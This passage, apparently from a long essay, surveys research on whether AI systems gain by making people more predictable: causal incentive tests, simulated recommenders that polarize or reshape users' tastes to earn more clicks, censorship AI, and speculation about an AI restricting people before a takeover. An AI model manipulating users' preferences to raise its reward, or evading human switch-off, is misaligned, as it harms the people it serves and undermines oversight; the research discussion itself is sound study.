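Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out an exact test for whether a system could gain by influencing some part of the world. The test uses a diagram with a box for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. An incentive to control something, X, is possible if and only if the arrows lead from the decision D through X to the reward U:

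D → X → U

For a recommender, D is the choice of posts, X is the user's opinions after reading them and U is the number of clicks. Posts can influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so there is a path from D through X to U. The opinions the user held before joining the site also influence her clicks, and the system would get more clicks if it could choose them. But no arrow leads from the posts to those earlier opinions, because she held them before she read the posts.

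The diagram stands for a comparison between two expected rewards. Leaving out the notation for what the system knows when it decides, a system has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the earlier example of the video app, ten political clips yield 8.5 expected clicks. If the viewer saw the same ten clips but her tastes developed as if she had been watching cooking, her chance of clicking would stay at 40 percent, and she would click on only 4 of them on average. The other 4.5 clicks come entirely from the change in her tastes, so the app has an incentive to cause that change.

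Everitt and colleagues proved that there can be no such incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that an incentive would exist for some set of numbers that fits the diagram. In a particular case, the posts might hardly affect anyone's opinions. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't compare the strength of incentives. A recommender might gain a little by changing people's tastes and much more by learning what they already like. The diagram also doesn't show whether the system would gain from narrower or broader tastes.

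Even a strong incentive may have no effect on what a system learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" when a behavior would improve a learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would show that behavior more often than chance, and "hidden" if not. A myopic recommender can have a present but hidden incentive to change its users. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because another strategy performs better.

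It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is pursuing such an incentive. An algorithm might show extreme posts because they get a lot of immediate clicks, and show them just as often if they didn't change anyone's opinions. Under the strict criterion proposed in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a recommender exploits its influence on users only if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't change what people like. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation but not on a real platform.

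People can also change when their preferences have no effect on the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, so a system has no incentive, in their sense, to change people in ways that don't affect its reward. The fixed picks in the Spotify podcast experiment are a similar case. The causal test identifies when a system could learn to change people because doing so increases its reward, which is the kind of change Russell's argument depends on.

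### Learners that made their own task easier

Krueger and colleagues designed two very simple tests to learn which learning algorithms discover these incentives. In both tests, any learner that could discover the incentive would be likely to pursue it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero. Its penalty is the sum of the squared errors, so the intended solution is to guess zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces the average to about 1.25, because making a slightly worse guess in each round makes the next round easier to predict.

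The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, while one that always defects loses half a point per round. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to count only points from the current round, so it was supposed to defect.

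Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although none of the learners looks ahead, one that made a sacrifice in earlier rounds may be having an easy round when the method compares scores, and it then gets copied. In large populations with frequent copying, learners often made the sacrifice, even though their scoring formula was the same.

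The same thing occasionally happened without a population. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too optimized only the current round's reward. An agent that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate in rounds that follow cooperation, and because those rounds have higher rewards, it can come to overvalue cooperating. This happened only under particular starting conditions. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

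Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step, so that another learner got the benefit of any sacrifice it made. In both tests, undesired behavior fell almost to the level seen in ordinary learners. The main exception was populations of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

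They then built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender puts the article it predicts she will choose at the top of the page. Seeing the article makes users of her type slightly more interested in its topic and, since total interest is fixed, less interested in the others. They also become more likely to return if the article suits their interests. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each trial used 20 learners.

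Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from changing its users.

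Context swapping didn't work on the news site. Each copy of the site came to have different users, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning among the ordinary recommenders, and the drift under population-based training continued much as before.

All the recommenders caused some drift because the researchers had built it into the simulation, but a change in the training method increased it. The researchers also scored the recommenders on how accurately they predicted choices, which rewarded predictability itself, as scoring them on clicks would not. Part of the gain in predictability came from a change in who used the site. A site can become easier to predict by losing its least predictable users, who may be just as unpredictable elsewhere. A researcher who measured predictability only on the site could mistake their departure for a change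 in people.

Companies might produce a similar effect without population-based training. Engineers often test two versions of a feed on different groups of users and keep the one that gets more engagement. Both versions may be myopic, but if the trial lasts several weeks and one version happens to turn its users into heavier clickers, their later clicks will count in its favor. Engineers who keep that version select for the change in users without knowing it happened.

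### A recommender that polarized its users

In work that first appeared in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. They note that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning, and that the usual designs contain a causal path through the user's preferences, which the system doesn't observe. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Anything the system learns about influencing people's interests has to come from their clicks.

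Their simulation makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The reward is one point per click. The five users begin with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
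| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on articles from her own side rises, to a maximum of 0.75. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They wanted to know whether the best policy would involve changing users, so they trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy.

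The recommender polarized four of the five users, all but the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on much more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rule had no effect on centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked. The three-stage pattern also appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the recommender on more extreme users who weren't included in its training.

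This is good evidence that a system can learn, from clicks alone, to change people indirectly. The recommender gave up clicks for a quarter of the session to gain more later, and did so only with users it could influence.

There is weaker evidence that manipulation earned the recommender much extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best, and the alternative earned about as much. They consider this a further cause for concern, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a safer one with similar rewards existed. But the alternative also polarized users somewhat by accident, since on average a third of its ten random choices would come from the opposing side. A recommender that could never polarize anyone would have made a clearer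 comparison.

### When steering pays

A simplified version of this simulation shows how much the result depends on the numbers chosen. In it, a user clicks on favored articles with a probability of 0.4 and on opposing ones with a probability of 0.1. If ten opposing articles are assumed to be enough to raise her chance of clicking on favored ones to the maximum of 0.75, each must raise it by about 6.5 percent of its current value. This version ignores the time the recommender needs to find out which side she is on.

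Over 30 rounds, a recommender that always shows favored articles expects 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One that steers her expects 10 × 0.1 = 1 click from the first ten rounds and 20 × 0.75 = 15 from the rest, which makes 16. For a session of n rounds, where n is more than 10, steering pays if:

1 + 0.75(n − 10) > 0.4n

This simplifies to 0.35n > 6.5, so n must be at least 19. Over 18 rounds, steering yields 7 clicks, compared with 7.2 for leaving her alone. Over 19 rounds, it yields 7.75, compared with 7.6. Steering this user therefore doesn't increase the reward of a recommender that counts fewer than 19 rounds, even though its recommendations can still affect her clicks by changing her preferences.

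Reinforcement learning systems often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. If each click counts 6 percent less than one a round earlier, steering users no longer increases the system's total discounted reward, even over 30 rounds. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a discount of only 0.1 percent per round, so the last click in a session counted almost as much as the first.

The result also depends on whether the user stays. Suppose each opposing article has a 3 percent chance of making her leave the app for good, while favored articles never do. She then has about a 74 percent chance of still using it after ten rounds, and steering yields 11.9 clicks on average, slightly fewer than not steering her. Users couldn't leave in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but real users can. A company that loses people when it shows them unwelcome content therefore has a commercial reason not to use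 this strategy, but that reason doesn't apply to changing people through content they enjoy.

In this example, the entropy of the user's responses doesn't track the recommender's reward. The entropy of her response to a favored article falls from 0.97 bits at the start to 0.81 at the end, so she becomes somewhat more predictable. But she is most predictable during the ten opposing articles, at 0.47 bits per response, when she ignores nearly everything and the recommender earns least. The recommender shows her those articles anyway because of the clicks it will get later.

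### Users who choose less randomly

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes closest to Russell's original claim, because they deliberately made some users' choices less random than others'. They represent a user's tastes and each item of content as directions, like points on a compass. An item engages her more the closer its direction is to her own. Where u stands for her tastes, x for an item and u·x for how well they match, her chance of choosing an item from a list is proportional to:

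e^(β u·x)

The number β sets how consistently she chooses what suits her. Suppose a list contains two equally common items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. She chooses the better item 73 percent of the time if β is 1 and 98 percent of the time if β is 4. Average engagement from the same list rises from 0.73 to 0.98, so a system that maximizes engagement does better when she chooses less randomly.

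Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's tastes, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. The simulated users all started with tastes around 130 degrees. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving them toward tastes that made their choices more regular. The researchers modeled how tastes change by adapting an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to find. For example, someone whose feed is full of football has a reason to become a football fan.

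The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many steps. They scored each one by how well its chosen items matched users' tastes at the time. They also scored the same items against users' initial tastes and against their "natural" tastes, meaning those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random content. The table gives the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, including those for versions that the researchers penalized for changing people.

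| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one. It did this by moving users far from their initial tastes and into one region, which made them more alike. Judged by their initial tastes, what they ended up choosing was worth about nothing. A company that measured only engagement would have seen no problem, because by then the users liked what they were getting.

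The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though not as far, so a short horizon doesn't stop recommendations from changing people.

To penalize change, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the equally weighted sum of all three scores. A system could then no longer do well by giving people new tastes and satisfying those. The penalized long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both their initial and their natural tastes. Its summed score was 16.05, compared with 6.33 for the unpenalized version, though some advantage was inevitable because it had trained on that measure. The more informative result is that engagement fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. Such a penalty can also discourage changes that users would welcome.

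The researchers could calculate these scores exactly because they had written the rules by which tastes changed. A real company would have to estimate them from past clicks. To imitate this, the researchers trained a model on records of simulated users and used it to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender. When they trained recommenders with this model instead of the true rules, the penalized long-horizon recommender still scored far better than the unpenalized one, at 15.52 against 3.36. The model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score, at 7.17, but ranked the two correctly. A company could in principle use such a model to compare recommenders before releasing them, if it had a good enough account of how its users make choices.

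The steering is weaker evidence about the real world. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions under which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that it might not do so in real settings. They gave users tastes that respond to the feed and made some of those tastes more rewarding for the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise built in the rule that opposing articles polarize people. Both studies show that a learning system can find and use such effects when they exist, but simulations can't show whether the effects are large enough in real people to be worth using.

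### More capable systems

Russell expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. He told the World Economic Forum that today's feed algorithms work from click histories, but a future system might know that people have minds and understand what each of them is susceptible to. The argument also applies to systems trained on human feedback. Krueger and colleagues note that such a system could improve its score by altering people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. For example, an AI assistant rewarded when people approve of its answers could earn more approval by giving better answers or by getting people used to worse ones.

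A more capable system would steer people in fewer rounds. If it needed only five opposing articles to raise the user's click rate from 0.4 to 0.75, steering would increase total clicks within 10 rounds instead of 19, so even a system with a fairly short horizon would get more clicks by steering. But a more capable system could also be better at finding what people already like. If it found articles that the same user clicked on 55 percent of the time without any change in her tastes, its expected total over 30 rounds would be 16.5 clicks, slightly more than the 16 that the original recommender gets by steering her.

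## The view that a better predictor has less need to simplify people

A recommender that can find articles its user already likes has less to gain from changing her tastes. Skeptics can extend this reasoning to powerful AI. Rulers and managers have often made people simpler because they couldn't cope with people's complexity, but a system with better information could adapt its plans to people as they are.

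The canteen that cooks before anyone orders shows how this might work. Suppose a diner exercises on half of all days. On those days she picks at random between pasta and curry, and on the others between soup and salad. Over a year she orders each dish equally often, so software that knows nothing else about her can cook the right dish only a quarter of the time. If it can see her exercise calendar, it will be right half the time. The calendar halves its uncertainty:

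H(dish) = 2 bits, but H(dish | calendar) = 1 bit

She eats exactly as she did before. Extra information of this kind never raises the average uncertainty and often lowers it. But the last bit of uncertainty comes from her whim at the counter, which the predictor can't learn from the calendar.

### Narrow categories instead of wide streets

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes a historical change of this kind. Paper bureaucracies fitted people into a few broad categories, and officials often rearranged society to match. For example, they imposed surnames for tax purposes, and in Paris the prefect Georges-Eugène Haussmann replaced cramped alleys with boulevards that exposed people to view. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, discards much less information. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities",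 and a viewer's choices can move her between them or create a new one. Phones, cars and doorbell cameras now record so much of ordinary life that Farrell and Fourcade see "no need for a new Haussmann" to make people visible.

| | Paper bureaucracy | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Few, broad and slow to change | Many, narrow and constantly updated |
| Source of information | Officials who count and register people | Devices that people use anyway |
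| Do people know their category? | Usually | Often not |
| When people react | They can protest, though officials may ignore them | Software reclassifies them automatically |

American lending went through a similar change. Until the 1970s, lenders judged applicants by characteristics such as sex and race and refused loans to whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black. After the law prohibited this, lenders developed scores for individuals. Some now use details as minor as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A lender that can tell neighbors apart in this way doesn't need them to be alike.

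Farrell and Fourcade don't present this as liberation, because companies still decide what their algorithms maximize and hierarchy "has only become less visible". Anyone could see on a map which neighborhoods the lenders had excluded, but someone with a low score may not know why she has it or who else is in the same position, so she will find it harder to join others in objecting.

The essay's examples are also mostly about legibility. A company that can classify people as they are may still gain from changing their behavior, as when a recommender steers its users. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, adds that the essay seems to describe the capitalist West, and that the Chinese or Russian version would probably look different. A government with cameras on every street might use them to enforce uniform rules, even though it no longer needs uniformity to keep track of people.

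Machine learning still simplifies what it records. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that developers train these models to perform well on average, which makes them worse at rare or novel cases. They expect language models to give officials a "cockeyed synopticon", a broad view assembled from summaries that have already lost detail. Such a system would still have trouble with someone who has an unusual job or family, so it would work better if she became more typical.

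### How a better model changes the price of steering

Suppose software schedules the cranes at a port, and the drivers' unpredictable breaks and shift swaps cost the port $30 million a year. Managers could steer the drivers with fixed shifts, bonuses and tracking. This would cost $20 million and remove the whole loss, for a net gain of $10 million.

Now suppose the port can buy a better model of the drivers for $5 million a year. The software can then plan around most of what they do, which cuts the loss to $10 million. Steering no longer pays, because it would cost $20 million to prevent a loss of $10 million. But the port may also learn from the model which drivers respond to a bonus and which will follow a friend's example. If this lowers the cost of steering to $8 million, steering pays again because it costs less than the loss it prevents.

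| Total yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Leave the drivers alone | Steer them |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 30 | 20 |
| Model, steering costs 20 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Model, steering costs 8 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Steering is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the loss that would remain without it. A better model can lower both amounts, so greater capability alone doesn't determine whether a system will simplify people. In this example, the port's incentive to steer drivers falls from $10 million to $2 million. If the model had lowered the cost of steering only to $12 million, the port would have done better to leave the drivers alone.

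A forecast also reduces only the losses that come from surprise. If the software predicts the drivers' strike a month ahead, it can send some ships elsewhere, but the cranes will still stand idle. Even perfect prediction would leave it with the same reason to prevent the strike.

In business, better information has sometimes led to tighter control. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a system that the Mrs. Fields Cookies chain developed in the 1980s. It forecast how many customers would come to each store, then told the staff when to mix dough, which cookies to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The system adapted to the customers but took decisions away from the managers. This makes sense because the company could control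 managers more easily than shoppers, since it was already paying the managers to follow instructions.

### Can a central system know enough?

Economists have argued for a century about the related question of whether central planning can work. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that it couldn't work well because nobody can gather all the knowledge it needs. Much of that knowledge is local, soon out of date or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that companies can copy and by letting one decision-maker process much more of it.

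They model a headquarters and N local managers. The number λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve on her own. Headquarters can process information about only K of the N local operations. If the managers are alike and their knowledge is transferable, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever:

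λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and each manager could achieve half the value alone, so α is 0.5. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 15 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. But if the managers can't pass on what they know, they should own the cafés instead, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their neighborhoods like.

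The model is about who should make decisions and doesn't cover how varied people's lives are. Still, managers who make fewer decisions have fewer ways to surprise headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to centralize many decisions, though they think people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations and turbulent periods.

Others doubt that any system could gather enough knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that much of what planners would need to know doesn't exist until someone acts. When Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979, Sony's research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but people came to want one partly because it existed. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a similar argument from the AI company Thinking Machines, which described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately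 held. The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* also rejects the claim that language models have made Hayek's problem obsolete.

If people keep creating knowledge that no model can anticipate, prediction won't fully replace control. But a system that needs new products and ideas would lose something by making everyone alike, because people might then stop inventing things like the Walkman.

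How much a powerful AI would lose by simplifying people depends on whether it could produce their practical, local knowledge itself. Scott called this knowledge metis. In a comment on his essay with Fourcade, Farrell suggested that machine learning may approximate skills that people can't put into words, which would weaken Hayek's objection. *The slovenly wilderness*, an essay on automation, argues that AI companies want customers to believe their systems can replace such knowledge and disempower the people who have it. An AI that could copy people's metis and invent things without them would have less reason to keep them varied.

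### What a controller loses when people hide

Censorship gives some of the best evidence that restricting people can make them harder to predict. Citizens who fear punishment change what they say, so the government's AI has less useful data to learn from. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how people evade censors by using puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones.

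Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think. More data didn't easily solve the problem.

Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 oppose the mayor. If they speak freely, a model has 300 examples of how opponents write. If fear silences all but three, the town looks almost unanimous and its daily behavior may be easier to forecast. But the model has very little data on the other 297, and they may all come out to protest on the same afternoon. Measuring only public behavior would show a fall in entropy but miss the growing risk of a large surprise.

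Yang's work also suggests that a censor can partly correct the AI's inaccuracy with data from freer countries, so a controller may need only some people to speak freely. Poor accuracy doesn't make control fail, either. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* reports on research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who concluded that AI has helped China's government suppress dissent.

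Better prediction wouldn't necessarily spare harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that a government has to decide how suspicious someone must look before it acts, and that a lower threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are planning a revolt, and a system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 plotters and 9,990 innocent people. A model that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent would still flag 999 innocent people, more than the number of plotters it catches. Some of those innocent people may then become opponents.

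### Forecasts that change what people do

People who know about a forecast can react to it. Farrell and Fourcade cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people may change their feelings and behavior partly because others have classified them. They may grow into the description or resist it. Some exploit the system. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* gives the example of Amazon drivers who hang phones in trees.

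A system can try to include these reactions in its model, but its forecasts may then start to steer people. Suppose a town has two restaurants, and people like to eat where it's lively. Without a forecast, they split evenly. If an app announces that one of the restaurants will be busy tonight, 90 percent of them go there. The forecast comes true whichever restaurant the app names, so accuracy can't determine which forecast to publish, and the choice affects where most people eat.

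An app scored on accuracy would have a reason to publish its forecasts, because its best guess about any one diner would then be right 90 percent of the time instead of half the time. The entropy of her choice would fall from 1 bit to 0.47. Here the system makes people's behavior simpler by predicting it. The skeptics' argument is stronger for forecasts that people never see, but people can't contest those forecasts.

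### When complexity is an advantage

Sotala made an exception to his proposal for cases when an agent has opponents. In *Simplifying the environment*, he noted that Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. An AI that handled complexity better than its competitors would have a reason to preserve it or add more.

A system can gain from complexity even if its own forecasts get worse. Suppose a trading firm earns a dollar whenever its software forecasts a price correctly and a rival's doesn't, and loses a dollar when the reverse happens. In a simple market, the firm's software is right 90 percent of the time and the rival's 88 percent, so the firm earns an average of 2 cents per forecast. In a complicated market, the figures are 70 and 50 percent, and it earns 20 cents. A firm paid only for accuracy would prefer the simple market.

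This is a good objection to the claim that simplification would serve almost any goal, because many goals involve competition. But a system might be able to make people easier for it to predict without making them easier for anyone else to predict. For example, an online store could guide its customers into regular habits and hide its sales data, so that its rivals would see much less of the pattern.

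Competing AIs also make the world harder to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn of a "red queen" situation, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. As machines become better at planning for contingencies, they create new ones for each other. If every company's forecasting software improves at once, each company may find its surroundings no easier to predict, and could still face pressure to simplify people.

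Sotala suggested that people might use complexity to defend themselves. They could set up what he called "active honeypots", arrangements that make the human response to a takeover much harder to model. If an AI had to remove these before a takeover, doing so would reveal its plans.

### Systems that no model can follow far

Some systems are hard to predict however good the model is. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated what happens when a ball bounces between three round disks. With disks 2 centimeters in radius and 5 centimeters apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by at least 5. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is:

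5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters ≈ 2.4 centimeters

This uncertainty is larger than a disk's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Making the launch a thousand times more precise lets us predict only about four more bounces. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes what seems to be an even stricter limit for the equations of fluid flow, a time beyond which forecasts fail no matter how small the initial uncertainty.

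Heninger noticed that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball, then aim it at ramps that return it to them. If parts of human society are similarly chaotic, even a very capable system might do better to keep people out of those parts, which would support Sotala's proposal.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. For example, fast control systems hold the hot, turbulent gas in a fusion reactor in place without forecasting its path far ahead. In economics, Millner and Heyen (2021) similarly argue in *Prediction* that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if decision-makers can adjust as they go.

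A system that reacts quickly can be good or bad for people's freedom, depending on what it adjusts. Port software that reassigns ships within seconds of a driver's break can let drivers rest whenever they like, while software that tells the driver to return to work within seconds leaves her much less freedom. The physicist Freeman Dyson summarized John von Neumann's hopes for computers and the weather as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control", according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*. An AI that treated society this way might leave people's routines alone and intervene in protests or elections, where small events can have large effects.

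### A system that can do without people

So far, the system has either needed people to do something or had to work around them. If it could do without them, it might have no reason to make them predictable. Suppose the port could replace its drivers with automatic cranes for $12 million a year, which is less than any option in the table costs. The port would then lay off the drivers and stop paying to model or steer their behavior, including when they take breaks.

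Cosmos Institute's essay lists replacing human participants among the ways AI might supposedly make planning work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that people may lose power as decisions move to the center. Workers may have less bargaining power and less reason to learn skills. Less education and participation could also weaken democracy.

Farmers treat animals similarly. They keep dairy cows on a schedule because they need the milk. They don't control the habits of the skylarks nesting in their fields, but they may destroy the nests when they cut the grass. Sotala quotes a well-known warning that an indifferent AI might harm people because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

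This is a serious objection to the prediction that a powerful AI would regiment people, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. It applies only once people can neither help nor hinder the system. Until then, people who could switch it off or compete with it for land and electricity would still affect its plans. A system might therefore restrict people while it depended on them and neglect them afterwards.

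### Choosing among plans that work

These comparisons show which plans would save money, but a system's design determines which plan it picks. With cheap steering and no automatic cranes, the port pays $13 million in total if it steers the drivers and $15 million if it leaves them alone. Software that minimizes cost will steer them, while software that first rules out plans for changing people and then picks the cheapest one left will leave them alone.

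We can call simplification a convergent instrumental goal only if we assume something about an AI's psychology, in the loose sense of how it finds and selects plans. Even if simplification would serve most goals, an AI might not pursue it, because systems with the same goal can differ in which methods they will use. The same is true even if most successful plans for some ambitious project involve controlling people, since "most" depends on how we weight the plans, and no AI has to draw its plans at random from the full list.

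Farrell and Shalizi go further and argue that large models are like libraries and markets, and are not early versions of agents with their own motives. They expect the important struggles to be among the people who use the models. The comparison is a better fit for a model that summarizes reports than for one that works toward a target over many steps. But even a system with no goals of its own can steer people toward a target its owner sets.

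The choice of plan also depends on how well the alternatives work. If nearly every workable plan involved steering people, developers would have to deliberately build a system that avoided it, and might have to accept many failures. AI safety researchers call the performance a system gives up to avoid harmful plans an alignment tax. For the port, the tax is $10 million a year without the model and $2 million with it, so better prediction can make it cheaper to leave people alone. Software trained only to cut costs would still steer the drivers to save the $2 million, unless the port's owners or the law ruled that out.

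## The view that people become more alike without any system aiming at it

The port's software would steer the drivers because steering saved money, but people can also become more alike when this serves no system's goal. If a million students ask the same assistant how to begin an essay, and it suggests similar openings to most of them, their essays will converge even if the assistant's developer would have preferred variety. On this view, people who look for incentives to simplify us are missing the main cause of sameness, and removing those incentives wouldn't remove the sameness.

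Researchers can test this view on tools that people already use, because it doesn't depend on a powerful AI or a long time horizon. Recommenders learn from choices they influenced, many people rely on the same few language models, and people adapt to whatever system judges them.

### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

People are more likely to choose whatever is at the top of a list, so the records that recommenders learn from reflect earlier recommendations as well as people's tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a recommender that keeps learning from such records.

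Their model has 100 users with fixed tastes, who each choose one item per round. A user picks the item with the highest value of:

n^(−0.8) × P

Here n is the item's place in the list and P is how much she expects to benefit from it, from 0 to 1. An item in first place with an expected benefit of 0.3 scores 0.3. An item in fifth place with an expected benefit of 0.9 scores only about 0.25, so she picks the first one. The recommender treats her choice as evidence of her taste. The next time it trains, it ranks similar items higher for her and for users with similar records. She and those users choose some of these items because they are ranked higher, which gives the recommender more of the same misleading evidence.

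Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users' choices were. It divides the number of items both users chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two users who each chose 50 items and have 20 in common score 20/80, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one that was given the exact benefit each user would get from each item.

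When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal one, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained after every round, the difference kept growing, with no matching benefit to users. This happened with all four realistic designs, including one that recommended popular items and one based on the choices of a user's friends. Users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap with the person most similar to them.

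The simulation is a clear example of users becoming more alike without any system aiming at it, because nothing rewarded a recommender for making them alike and their tastes never changed. It doesn't show that individuals became more predictable, because the Jaccard index compares people with one another, and the simulated users could choose each item only once, so they couldn't fall into a routine. The effect may also be fairly easy to reduce. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the records to correct for earlier recommendations, and users became less alike and benefited more.

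Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight types of recommender, retrained every month, and varied how often people followed the recommendations.

On the Amazon data, three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers when people always followed recommendations rather than never. When people followed one of these recommenders 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, they bought 36 percent more coffee and 86 percent fewer electrical outlets. On the Last.fm data, the recommenders' effect on overlap ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about 15 percent. Music listeners had far more items to choose from and overlapped much less to begin with.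 The same software can therefore make people much more alike in one market and have little effect on similarity in another.

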